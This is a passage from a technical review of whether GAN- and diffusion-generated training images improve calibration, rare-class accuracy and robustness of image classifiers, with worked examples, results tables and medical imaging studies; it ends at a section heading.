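Low clean accuracy can't explain all of these losses. SynCLR was more accurate than MoCo v3 on clean photographs but less accurate on corrupted and attacked ones. Singh and colleagues think that real photographs already contain some noise and blur that generated images lack. Differences between training methods may also contribute, because another self-supervised model trained on real images, MAE, scored only 1.3% under attack.

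### Mixing in real images

Training on real and generated images together gave better calibration than training on either kind alone. Singh and colleagues used a replacement design, holding the total number of images fixed while comparing CLIP models trained on real images, generated images, or a random mixture of both. The cells again give accuracy in percent and ECE.

| Training images | 64 million | 128 million | 256 million | 371 million |
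|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 55 / 0.22 | 60 / 0.19 | 65 / 0.16 | 66 / 0.14 |
| Generated | 47 / 0.25 | 51 / 0.20 | 54 / 0.17 | 55 / 0.16 |
| Mixed | 56 / 0.16 | 62 / 0.13 | 65 / 0.11 | 66 / 0.11 |

At 256 and 371 million images, the mixed and real-only models were equally accurate, but the mixed models had a lower ECE. Since accuracy doesn't explain the difference, this is the study's best evidence that generated images can improve calibration. Mixing also removed the weakness to corruption and attack. At 371 million images, the mixed and real-only models both kept 52% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, while the model trained only on generated images kept 31%.

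The advantage might still be easy to reproduce without generated images. CLIP's confidence depends on a temperature that it learns while matching images to captions, and this training doesn't tune the temperature for choosing among the ImageNet classes. Singh and colleagues compared the models without recalibrating them, so fitting a new temperature to each might have removed the difference.

### Teaching a classifier to be unsure with a GAN

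One early experiment did measure the ECE of image classifiers trained with a GAN, but the GAN had an unusual job. In Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, the GAN's images serve as examples about which the classifier should be unsure. The classifier minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\left[\text{KL}\big(U \,\Vert\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

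The first term is the usual log loss on real images. In the second, U gives every class the same probability, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the classifier's probabilities on a GAN image are from U. The number β sets the weight of this penalty.

The generator also minimizes the second term, which pushes it toward images on which the classifier has low confidence. It must also fool a discriminator, which keeps its output close to the real images. Together these objectives should produce images just outside the edge of the real distribution. The researchers expected a classifier with low confidence all around this edge to have low confidence further out as well.

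The effect depends heavily on which images the classifier is trained to be unsure about. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. It then rejected 99.8% of other SVHN photographs, but only 10.5% of those in LSUN, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, compared with 14.0% after ordinary training. Using the GAN's boundary images instead raised LSUN rejection to 39.1%. For an SVHN classifier, the GAN raised LSUN rejection from 46.3% to 98.9%. All these figures use a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The researchers tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each outside dataset, so those datasets weren't entirely new to the method.

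The next table gives ECE on ordinary test images, in percentage points.

| Training | Temperature scaling | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 18.45 | 5.30 |
| With boundary GAN | No | 14.62 | 5.13 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 7.07 | 2.80 |
| With boundary GAN | Yes | 6.19 | 1.39 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling alone lowered ECE by 11.4 points, three times as much as training on GAN-generated images did. It also cut the advantage of training on those images from 3.8 points to 0.9. On SVHN, that advantage grew from 0.2 points to 1.4 after temperature scaling, so recalibration doesn't always remove a difference that arose in training. Lee and colleagues report the best test result for each method but not the spread between runs, so gaps of about one point may be due to chance.

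In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) questioned whether boundary images are enough. Lee and colleagues used ReLU networks, a common type in which each raw score changes linearly with distance far from the training data. The gap between the two highest scores therefore almost always keeps growing, and confidence approaches 100%. Pixel values have fixed limits, so this argument doesn't apply directly to images. But in a test with two clusters of points on a plane, a classifier trained to be unsure just outside the clusters was still highly confident about many points further away.

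Vernekar and colleagues also found that the GAN's points covered only part of the boundary. Lee and colleagues had shown better coverage in a similar test, but they had started from a classifier that already had information about where the outside points lay. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) presents another way to generate boundary points, and these points surrounded the clusters more completely. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) instead uses a GAN to find outside examples on which the classifier is wrongly confident.

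Vernekar and colleagues recommended adding a "reject" class for out-of-distribution examples, which worked in their two-dimensional test. Lee and colleagues had already tried this on images, but their CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with house numbers as the reject class, rejected none of the LSUN scenes. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that such failures may arise when the out-of-distribution examples used in training don't closely follow the boundary of the in-distribution data.

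None of this work shows how training on ordinary labelled GAN images affects a classifier's confidence. Those images train the classifier to make confident predictions, unlike the boundary images, which train it to make low-confidence ones.

### Few results for ordinary GAN images

Few studies report ECE, Brier score or log loss for image classifiers trained on real images plus labelled GAN images, even in medicine, where doctors may act on the predicted risk. The chest X-ray study mentioned above is typical in reporting AUROC.

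Recent medical evidence comes from other generators. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on images from Nano Banana, Google's general-purpose image generator, and tested them on real scans. They plotted predicted risk against how often patients had the disease. For pneumonia and kidney stones, the curves were closer to perfect calibration than those of classifiers trained on real images. In other tasks, the classifiers trained on generated images tended to overestimate risk. AUROC did not reveal this overestimation, because it was close to that of the real-image classifiers on all tasks.

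To justify the extra compute of a generator, GAN images would also have to improve calibration more than methods that don't need one. In *Studying the Impact of Augmentations on Medical Confidence Calibration* (2023), CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels, lowered a ResNet-50's ECE on chest X-rays from 0.068 to 0.035. For the larger ResNet-101, mixup, which blends two whole images and their labels, lowered ECE from 0.115 to 0.034. Blanking out part of each image slightly raised the ResNet-50's ECE.

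In *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, May, Caton and Dondio (2026) tested four data augmentation methods on photographs of skin lesions. All four lowered ECE for both of their networks. The best result came from a method that applies one random alteration to an image, which lowered ECE from 0.050 to 0.018 with almost no change in AUROC. However, only about 60 of their roughly 3,300 test images would have shown a melanoma. On such a set, a model that called every lesion benign with 98.2% confidence would have an ECE near zero but detect no melanomas, so differences of a few hundredths in ECE are weak evidence of how well a model is calibrated for patients with melanoma.

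### A better design, from patient records

The most careful test of GAN data and calibration used tables of patient records instead of images. In *Calibration-Aware Conditional Synthetic Augmentation under Explicit Feasibility Constraints*, Saba, Saeed and Candelieri (2026) predicted miscarriage from data collected by phones and health sensors. They set aside about 10,000 records to choose their settings and split the other 40,000 in 20 different ways, each time using 60% for training, 20% for recalibration and 20% for testing. For each split, they trained a new conditional GAN on the training set and added 4,000 generated records to the roughly 24,000 real ones, a mixing ratio of about 0.17.

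For every split, one logistic regression was fitted to the real records and another to the enlarged set, and both were recalibrated on the same real records. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the model's scores, while isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. The calibration slope in the table is 1 for a well-calibrated model and above 1 when the model's probabilities are too close to the average.

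| Recalibration | Training records | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Real | 0.123 | 0.236 | 0.665 | 1.387 |
| None | Real + GAN | 0.052 | 0.236 | 0.663 | 1.139 |
| Platt | Real | 0.098 | 0.236 | 0.663 | 0.994 |
| Platt | Real + GAN | 0.095 | 0.236 | 0.663 | 0.994 |
| Isotonic | Real | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 1.002 |
| Isotonic | Real + GAN | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 1.002 |

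Without recalibration, the GAN records lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.071 when predictions were grouped into bins of equal width. With bins containing equal numbers of predictions, the error fell by only 0.007, which could be due to chance. The Brier score fell by only 0.001, and AUROC stayed at 0.641. After recalibration, the two models' results were almost identical. Isotonic regression on real records alone also reached a far lower ECE than the GAN records did.

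The slopes show that the model trained only on real data was underconfident and that training on GAN-generated records made predictions more extreme. The paper describes this as reducing over-dispersion, which would make predictions less extreme. The predictions likely became more extreme because the GAN's training penalized records that didn't clearly match their labels. If so, clean, typical examples raised the model's confidence, and this improved calibration only because confidence had been too low.

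The table also shows why one metric isn't enough to assess calibration. Platt scaling raised the augmented model's ECE from 0.052 to 0.095, although the calibration slope improved and log loss stayed the same. Saba and colleagues give ECE less weight here because many records had tied or nearly tied scores.

The data were weaker than the study's design. Impossible values appeared in 87.5% of the generated records before the researchers repaired them. Records from one person could also appear in both the training and test sets, because the file didn't identify participants. A logistic regression with 15 inputs can't memorise its training data as a deep network can, so GAN images might reduce overfitting more in an image classifier. The result still shows how researchers who skip recalibration could credit a GAN with a benefit that a simple correction provides.

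### What recalibration achieves when the test images change

Saba and colleagues drew their recalibration and test records from the same source. Roschewitz and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the test images come from a different scanner, laboratory or region, or have a different style.

Before recalibration, combining label smoothing with a penalty on very confident predictions roughly halved ECE under shift on two tasks with everyday photographs. After recalibration, none of the training methods designed for calibration consistently beat ordinary training. Recalibration might also remove the effect of GAN images on calibration, because they too change training, and a few wrong labels among them work much like label smoothing.

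Roschewitz and colleagues improved on ordinary recalibration under distribution shift by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out images used for recalibration. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough. This helped on all eight tasks, including medical ones, and simple temperature scaling did as well as a method designed for shifted images. The textures probably help because no class is right for them, so they lower the fitted confidence, which sometimes worsens calibration on ordinary images.

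Averaging the predictions of three classifiers also improved calibration under shift. It worked best when the researchers recalibrated each classifier first and left out the textures. Starting from a large pretrained model helped regardless of the recalibration method.

A single temperature can't fix every problem that GAN images might cause. Suppose a classifier always reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time on common kinds of image, but only 60% of the time on a rare kind that its GAN never produced. If the rare kind makes up 10% of ordinary images, overall accuracy is 91.5%, and temperature scaling lowers the confidence to match, giving an ECE of zero on the ordinary test set. If the rare kind makes up half the images at another hospital, accuracy there is 77.5%, and the recalibrated classifier is overconfident by 14 points.

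Generated images may be more useful for recalibration than for training. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes using generated street scenes to fit temperatures for 40 networks that label every pixel of an image. The scenes imitated the conditions the networks would face, which a closed-set GAN couldn't do. This improved calibration for 72.5% of the networks on real images from one shifted dataset, and for more than 90% under four other shifts. Real images of the new conditions worked better, but they are often unavailable.

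*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) describes a newer method that needs no images of the new conditions. The method measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's feature space, and moves the prediction towards a cautious default as the distance grows. It learns how quickly to do this from ordinary held-out images. In the paper's tests, the method improved calibration under shift, including for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers.

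### The comparison that is still needed

An image study could follow Saba and colleagues' design by training one classifier on real images and another on the same images plus labelled GAN images. Both classifiers would train for the same number of steps, and the study would repeat the comparison with several GANs and seeds. A third classifier, trained with mixup or CutMix, would show whether GAN images improve calibration more than these simpler methods do.

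Each classifier would need its own temperature, fitted on real images that neither the classifier nor the GAN had trained on. If the GAN had trained on those images, the classifier would already have trained on similar images. It might then do unusually well on the images used for fitting, and the fitted temperature would leave it overconfident on new ones.

The tests should cover ordinary images, corrupted images and at least one natural shift, such as new photographs or another hospital's scans. For each test set, researchers should report accuracy, Brier score, log loss and ECE with more than one choice of bins, before and after recalibration. If the GAN-trained classifier is better calibrated only before recalibration, then recalibrating with a single fitted parameter could replace the GAN as a way to improve calibration. An advantage that persists on shifted images after recalibration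 would be much stronger evidence that GAN images make a classifier's confidence more reliable.

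## Generating images for rare classes

An ordinary classifier trained on imbalanced classes tends to perform poorly on the rare ones, and in medicine a rare class may be the one that matters most. A GAN can generate more training images of a rare class, but it also has few real examples to learn from, so its images tend to be worst for the classes where extra data would be most useful.

### Why ordinary GANs fail on a rare class

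In *BAGAN*, Mariani, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) illustrated the problem by removing 97.5% of the zeros from MNIST, leaving about 150. A GAN trained on all the digits without labels can fool its discriminator while almost never generating a zero, and one trained only on the zeros has too few examples to learn from. On CIFAR-10, even 3,000 images of one class were too few, and the GAN generated almost the same image every time.

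A class-conditional GAN trained on every digit has a different problem, because it generates zeros as often as any other digit even though real zeros are rare. Zeros make up about 0.27% of the real images. If half the discriminator's images are generated and these are spread evenly over the ten digits, zeros make up 10% of the generated images, and the best possible discriminator gives even a perfect zero only a 3% chance of being real. The discriminator therefore learns to reject anything that looks like a zero, and the generator can lower its loss by drawing some other digit. Mariani and colleagues saw this with ACGAN, a class-conditional GAN that sometimes drew a speed limit sign when they asked for a rare warning sign.

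### BAGAN, step by step

BAGAN (balancing GAN) learns from all the classes together and applies the features they share to the rare class. For example, warning signs share a triangular border, so the generator can learn the border from common signs and needs images of the rare sign only to learn the symbol inside. Training has three steps.

1. An autoencoder trains on all the images, without labels. Its encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list.
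2. The generator starts with the decoder's weights, and the early layers of the discriminator start with the encoder's. The encoder also turns the real images of each class c into latent vectors, and BAGAN fits a normal distribution to them, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. To draw class c, the generator takes a random vector from that distribution.
3. The two networks train against each other. The discriminator assigns each image to one of the n real classes or to an extra class, "fake", and the generator tries to get each image assigned to the class it was asked for.

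ACGAN's discriminator makes two judgements, whether an image is real and which class it shows, and for a rare class these can give the generator conflicting training signals. BAGAN combines them into one judgement. It also limits fake images to one in n + 1 of those the discriminator sees. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the MNIST example, if real images appear in their natural proportions, a perfect zero now has a 21% chance of being real.

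Mariani and colleagues tested BAGAN on MNIST, CIFAR-10, photographs of five kinds of flower, and a dataset of 43 classes of traffic signs with 210 to 2,250 images per class. The traffic sign classes were already imbalanced. In the other datasets, they removed between 40% and 97.5% of the images in one class, replaced them with generated images, trained a ResNet-18, and measured its accuracy on that class. They repeated this for every class.

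BAGAN was a better source of training images than ACGAN or the single-class GAN. It gave the best accuracy on traffic signs and, in most settings, on digits, but mirroring the real images worked better on CIFAR-10 and flowers. Mirroring did worst on digits and signs, where it can change or destroy an image's meaning, so BAGAN came first only where the one simple alternative tested was unsuitable. The comparison didn't include repeating the rare images or giving them more weight. The reported accuracy is also only for the rare class, and a classifier can raise it by choosing that class more often.

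### BAGAN-GP

BAGAN becomes unstable when the classes look alike. Its autoencoder never learns the labels, so the latent vectors of similar classes overlap and the generator produces images that mix them. Huang and Jafari (2020) introduced BAGAN-GP in *Improved Balancing GAN*. They gave the autoencoder each image's label and added a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing too steeply between similar images. They also trained the discriminator to reject real images with wrong labels.

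They tested it on a version of Fashion-MNIST with 4,166 T-shirts but only 73 pairs of trousers, a version of CIFAR-10 with 3,490 aeroplanes but only 71 automobiles, and a set of blood cell images. Most of the cells are normal, and the rest show three stages of malaria. The table gives the FID for each cell class, measured against real validation images.

| | Normal | Ring | Schizont | Trophozoite |
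|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 5,600 | 292 | 106 | 887 |
| FID of BAGAN images | 198.0 | 213.7 | 278.8 | 184.9 |
| FID of BAGAN-GP images | 88.6 | 148.0 | 194.5 | 115.9 |
| FID of the real training images | 20.5 | 93.7 | 127.4 | 58.0 |

BAGAN-GP improved the FID of every class, but the scores for rare cells are hard to interpret because there were only 27 real schizonts to compare with, and small samples inflate FID. Even real schizonts scored 127.4. In an earlier version of the model, sampling every class equally often from the generator lowered the FID of ring cells from 211.7 to 153.0 but raised that of normal cells from 77.8 to 97.4.

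Huang and Jafari didn't train a classifier on any of these images. They expected a large benefit for classifiers but left that to future work. Their results don't show this benefit, because FID is a poor guide to usefulness.

### Newer generators against simpler remedies

Most newer studies use long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have many images and most have few. ImageNet-LT has 115,846 photographs in 1,000 classes, with 5 to 1,280 per class. The most imbalanced standard version of CIFAR-100-LT has 500 images in its largest class and 5 in its smallest. The test sets have the same number of images in each class.

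Several remedies for class imbalance take little compute and need no generator. Resampling uses the rare images more often, and reweighting makes errors on them count for more. Classifier retraining (cRT) learns features from the imbalanced data and then retrains only the last layer on balanced samples. Balanced Softmax builds the class frequencies into the training loss, so the network doesn't have to learn them. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (July 2026) still described it as a particularly strong baseline. According to the same paper, synthetic points placed near class boundaries in feature space tend to fall close to the common classes and can distort what the classifier learns about a rare class.

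Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) provide the most informative test of a closed-set generator in *DiffuLT*. They trained a diffusion model, not a GAN, on CIFAR-100-LT alone and added generated images until every class had 500. A ResNet-32's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 50.7%, compared with 42.3% for cRT and 48.9% for the best competing method they list. On classes with fewer than 20 real images, its accuracy rose from 9.1% to 29.0%.

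Accuracy depended on how the images were generated, weighted and filtered. With an ordinary diffusion model and no other adjustments, it was 43.8%, below several methods that generate no images. A diffusion model adapted to imbalanced data gave 45.6%, and counting each generated image as 0.3 of a real one raised this to 48.4%. Filtering the generated images raised it to 50.7%. The filter discarded a quarter of them, those for which a classifier trained on the original data gave the intended class a probability below one in two million. Shao and colleagues chose the filter with the highest accuracy of those they compared, so 50.7% may be slightly optimistic. The final training set was also almost four times as large as the original, and longer training may explain part of the gain.

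To find where the improvement came from, they also varied how many real images of the common classes they used to train the generator, and generated images only for the other classes. Accuracy on those classes was 25.0% without generated images, 26.0% when the generator was trained on no common classes, and 32.8% when it was trained on all of them. Most of the benefit depended on images of common classes, which supports the idea behind BAGAN. *Salient Concept-Aware Generative Data Augmentation* (2025) suggests the same explanation for its long-tailed results. But diffusion models still do poorly on the rarest classes. According to *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025), an ordinary diffusion model generates images that cluster around the few training examples.

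In *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023) used a version of Stable Diffusion to generate images for ImageNet-LT. They trained a classifier on the real images, steered the generator during denoising towards images this classifier was unsure about, and then trained a new classifier on the real and generated images. The table shows their accuracies and those of Shao and colleagues, in percent. "Many" covers classes with over 100 real images and "few" those with under 20.

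| Network | Method | Generator | Overall | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | None | 41.6 | 64.0 | 33.8 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ADRW (reweighting) | None | 54.1 | 62.9 | 52.6 | 37.1 |
| ResNet-50 | DiffuLT | Closed-set diffusion | 56.2 | 63.2 | 55.4 | 39.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Ordinary training | None | 43.4 | 65.3 | 36.5 | 8.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Balanced Softmax | None | 51.0 | 60.9 | 48.8 | 32.1 |
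| ResNeXt-50 | GLMC (uses mixup) | None | 57.2 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 42.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Class name as prompt | Web-trained diffusion | 57.9 | 64.8 | 54.6 | 50.3 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Classifier feedback | Web-trained diffusion | 64.7 | 69.8 | 62.3 | 59.1 |

The closed-set generator beat reweighting by about two points, but GLMC, which uses no generator, did slightly better on a somewhat different network. These comparisons are rough because both papers seem to take many results for competing methods from earlier publications, and the same four numbers for cRT appear under ResNet-50 in one paper and ResNeXt-50 in the other.

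The web-trained generator helped the rarest classes far more, probably in large part because it had already learned what those classes look like. When Askari-Hemmat and colleagues added its images to a method that starts from CLIP, which was also trained on web images, overall accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 77.3%, but accuracy on the rarest classes still rose by five points.

### How many images to add

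Researchers usually generate images until all classes are the same size. Chen and colleagues did this for ImageNet-LT by adding about 1.16 million synthetic images, ten times the number of real ones. *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* (2026) also generated enough images to bring every class up to the size of the largest, but then filtered out poor ones.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, examined when this rule is right. Take two classes, with n₀ real examples of the common one and n₁ of the rare one, and add ñ synthetic examples of the rare one. The aim is a low balanced risk R, the average of the two classes' losses with each class counting half. Training instead minimises the risk on the enlarged set, which is

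$$\tilde R(\theta) = R(\theta) + \left(\pi_0 - \tfrac12\right)\varphi(\theta) + \tilde\pi\,\psi(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, π₀ is the common class's share of the enlarged set, and π̃ is the synthetic share. The asymmetry φ is the average loss on common examples minus the average loss on real rare examples. The generator's error ψ is the average loss on synthetic rare examples minus the average loss on real rare examples.

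With 9,000 common and 1,000 rare examples, π₀ − ½ is 0.4 and the training risk is R + 0.4φ. Adding 8,000 synthetic rare examples makes the classes equal in size, which removes the distortion φ but introduces another, giving a risk of R + 0.44ψ. Reweighting the real examples would also remove φ, without introducing ψ. In this framework, generated examples are therefore preferable to reweighting only if they are more varied than a few heavily weighted real ones.

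A distortion matters only if it moves the trained model, so Ma and Zhang look at the gradients of φ and ψ at the best balanced model. If the gradient of φ is zero there, both classes already pull equally on the weights and the imbalance does no first-order harm. This happens, for example, when the two classes are mirror images of each other and a linear model without an intercept separates them. In such cases, realistic synthetic data cannot speed up learning, and a large amount can make the model worse. In simulations with 2,000 common and 100 rare examples, three realistic generators, including one given the true distribution except for its mean, failed to help and usually did harm as the share of synthetic data grew. Only a generator that drew from the true distribution kept improving the model.

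When the imbalance does matter, equalizing the classes is about right if the generator's error is negligible or unrelated to the difference between the classes, but not if the error lies along that difference. In one of Ma and Zhang's examples, the common class centres on 0, the rare class on 1, and the synthetic examples on 0.5. Each synthetic example corrects too little, so the distortions cancel only with 32,000 synthetic examples, four times the 8,000 that would equalize the classes. If the classes are only equalized, some error remains however much data there is. If the synthetic examples centred on 1.5 instead, the same formula gives 6,400. No number of synthetic examples can cancel an error at right angles to the class difference.

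Nobody knows these directions in practice, so Ma and Zhang recommend trying several numbers of synthetic examples around the usual one and keeping whichever gives the lowest balanced loss on held-out real examples. They tested this rule on health records, not images, predicting death, sepsis and septic shock for about 51,000 hospital admissions. The generators were simple methods that interpolate between patients' records or add noise to them, not GANs. The best number varied with the task, the generator and the classifier. When a support vector machine predicted death, the best number was often 40% to 60% of the usual one. The rule came close to the best result in each case.

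Their theory assumes a fixed number of input features and a well-behaved loss, so it doesn't strictly cover deep networks. The weights in *DiffuLT* do agree with it, though, because the best setting that Shao and colleagues tried left the classes unequal. A class with five real images and 495 generated ones, with each generated image counting 0.3, has a total weight of 153.5, compared with 500 for the largest class.

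Applying the rule to images would take a lot of computation. Five-fold validation with ten candidate numbers requires training fifty classifiers and five GANs, one per fold so that no GAN trains on the images used to evaluate it. The rule also requires enough real images of the rare class to measure the loss reliably, and 20 images are too few.

### What balancing does to confidence

A classifier's confidence depends partly on how common each class was in training. If a disease affects 10% of patients but half the training images show it, the classifier will overestimate the risk even if every generated image is perfect. Resampling and reweighting have the same effect.

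Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds of a class are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. They equal the evidence in the image multiplied by the odds of the class before anyone sees the image. Balancing changes only the second factor, so one can replace the training frequency t with the real frequency r:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{r/(1-r)}{t/(1-t)}$$

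Here q is the classifier's output and p is the corrected probability. With r = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the last factor is 1/9. An output of 0.5 means odds of 1, which become 1/9, or a probability of 0.10. An output of 0.8 means odds of 4, which become 4/9, or about 0.31. With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its real frequency to its training frequency, then rescales the results to sum to one.

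Temperature scaling cannot make this correction in a two-class problem because it leaves an output of 0.5 unchanged at any temperature, and the correct probability here is 0.10. Platt scaling can, because it can also shift the fitted curve sideways.

The correction assumes that the classifier is well calibrated on its training mixture and that the synthetic images match the real class. If the GAN leaves out some kinds of image, the correction can make risk estimates less accurate. Suppose the training set contains 9,000 healthy scans, 1,000 real diseased scans and 8,000 generated diseased scans, but the GAN never produces an unusual form of the disease, so the generated scans add no evidence about that form. For a scan of this kind with a true risk of 50%, a well-fitted classifier correctly outputs 0.5, and the correction lowers it to 0.10. The corrected figure would therefore underestimate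 risk most for patients with the form of the disease that the GAN missed.

Few long-tailed image studies measure calibration. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) measures it for classifiers trained on generated images that mix features of two classes and have labels reflecting the mix. It reports higher accuracy and lower ECE on long-tailed data than mixup and several mixup variants designed for imbalance. However, training on those images teaches the classifier intermediate levels of confidence, so the result doesn't carry over to ordinary GAN images with a single label. Low ECE on a class-balanced test set would also not guarantee good calibration where one class is rare.

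### Rare groups and misleading backgrounds

Imbalance can also exist within a class. In NICO++, a dataset of images of 60 kinds of animals and objects in six settings such as grass or water, some combinations of class and setting have 811 training images and others have none. Researchers measure robustness here by worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues generated 229,000 images so that every combination had 811 images. With ordinary text prompts, average accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.0%, but worst-group accuracy went from 35.0% to 32.7%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Retraining the last layer with cRT gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.3% without any generated images. Using feedback from the classifier to guide image generation raised it to 49.2%, so the content of the images mattered more than having equal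 numbers of them.

Generated images can even create a new misleading cue. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, explain this with waterbirds, which usually appear on water, and landbirds, which usually appear on land. Suppose a training set has 950 photographs of each type of bird on its usual background and 50 on the other, and we add 900 generated landbirds on water and 900 generated waterbirds on land. The background alone no longer predicts the type of bird. But if the classifier can recognise traces left by the generator, it can learn that a real image with water shows a waterbird and a generated one shows a landbird, and the reverse for land. This rule is right for 97.4% of the training images without using the bird itself, but wrong for every real landbird on water.

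Adding images can't remove this cue entirely, because bird and background are still correlated in the real photographs. In the earlier example of cows and camels, generated images therefore weaken the background cue only if the classifier can't easily distinguish them from real ones.

The same danger applies to a rare class when all the generated images belong to it. With 9,000 common images, 1,000 real rare ones and 8,000 generated ones, a classifier that relies only on the fingerprint gets 94.4% of the training images right but recognises none of the real rare images. Also generating some images of the common class would make the fingerprint less informative.

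Qraitem and colleagues train the classifier in two separate stages, first on balanced generated images and then on real ones, so that it never has to tell the two apart. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images for two face datasets and one animal dataset. The two-stage method did as well as or better than training on real and generated images together at every level of bias tested, and on one face dataset it raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten points. Training on the real images can bring back the original bias, so they combine the second stage with methods such as resampling.

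GANs can provide images for rare groups by altering real photographs. *Model Patching* (2020) used CycleGAN to translate photographs from one group into counterparts in another, then trained the classifier to treat both versions alike. This narrowed the accuracy gap between groups by up to 10% compared with the best earlier methods, and replacing CycleGAN with conventional alterations widened the gap by 3.35%. The method needs enough images of each group to learn the translation, and *RealPatch* (2022) describes it as not applicable to a training set of 2,000 images.

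Worst-group accuracy measures how well a classifier does in settings that are rare in the training set, but not in conditions missing from it, such as a new camera, fog or another hospital's scanner. None of the long-tailed results above includes tests of the rare classes on corrupted or newly collected images.

### What studies of GANs and imbalance measure

Yadav, Sihag and Vijay (2025) surveyed how researchers use GANs for imbalanced data in *Rebalancing the Scales*. They started with 3,041 records from four databases and kept 100 papers. They selected papers on tabular data, such as bank transactions and patient records, so the survey describes practice in a neighbouring field rather than in image research.

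Ninety of the papers report common measures such as accuracy, precision, recall, F1 (which combines precision and recall) or AUROC. Thirty-four use measures designed for imbalance, such as balanced accuracy. At most eight use the Brier score, which the survey groups with other measures. The survey's list includes neither ECE nor log loss, and none of its research questions concerns distribution shift.

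These habits can make a GAN look more useful than it is. F1 depends on the threshold above which a prediction counts as positive, usually 0.5. If the rare class makes up 10% of the data and a GAN brings it to 50%, a threshold of 0.5 on the new classifier corresponds to a threshold of about 0.10 on the old one. F1 and recall may then rise only because the classifier predicts the rare class more often, which lowering the old classifier's threshold would have achieved without a GAN. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but it can't detect predicted probabilities that are far too high.

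## Medical images and tests at other hospitals

Medicine is the main field test for generated images because it combines scarce data with real distribution shifts. Data are scarce because experts have to label the images, privacy rules make them hard to share, and some diseases are rare, which also makes the classes uneven. The distribution shifts when a classifier trained at one hospital is used at another, where the scanners, staining methods and patients differ. Yet only 24% of published studies test their algorithms on outside patients or compare the results with those of clinical experts, according to a finding cited in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024).

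### Two early GAN studies

*GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance* (Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues, 2018) classified 182 liver lesions on CT scans from one hospital: 53 cysts, 64 metastases and 65 haemangiomas (benign tumours). The researchers divided the patients into three groups, trained the classifier on two and tested it on the third, then rotated the groups. They trained a separate GAN for each kind of lesion, using the same split.

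The classifier was right about 57% of the time without augmentation and 78.6% with rotated, flipped, shifted and rescaled copies. Adding GAN images raised accuracy to 85.7%, increasing the number of correctly classified lesions from 143 to 156. Average sensitivity, the share of each kind of lesion that the classifier recognised, rose by the same amount. Average specificity, the share of other lesions that it correctly ruled out, rose from 88.4% to 92.4%. The net gain came from fewer mix-ups between metastases and haemangiomas, which fell from 36 to 23. However, the researchers used the same results to choose the best of six amounts of GAN images and to report the gain, which probably exaggerates it. They also had no scans from a second hospital.

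Bowles, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Augmentation*, examined how the benefit depends on the amount of real data. They trained networks for segmentation, which here meant marking fluid on CT scans of the brain and white-matter lesions on MR scans. When they reduced the real data, they reduced it for the GAN too. They repeated each experiment 8 times on CT and 14 times on MR. The table gives Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the network's markings and an expert's; a perfect match scores 100. In the GAN rows, the training data include one generated image patch for each real one.

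| Training data | All real data | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, real | 88.9 | 86.0 | 76.9 |
| CT, real + GAN | 89.3 | 86.9 | 78.4 |
| MR, real | 66.0 | 61.4 | 52.2 |
| MR, real + GAN | 64.8 | 62.8 | 55.7 |

The GAN helped most when real data were scarce, and on MR it lowered the score when all the real data were available. The benefit with scarce data differs from Shmelkov and colleagues' result on small subsets of CIFAR-10, where a GAN trained on the same few images made the classifier worse.

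Both CT rows include rotated copies of the real images. In a separate comparison with a tenth of the CT data, rotation alone raised the score from 75.1 to 76.9, while GAN images alone raised it to 76.3. Bowles and colleagues conclude that a GAN can fill gaps between training images but can't go beyond their extremes without alterations such as rotation. If so, a GAN trained at one hospital can't be expected to imitate images from a very different scanner at another.

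### Diffusion images in three specialties

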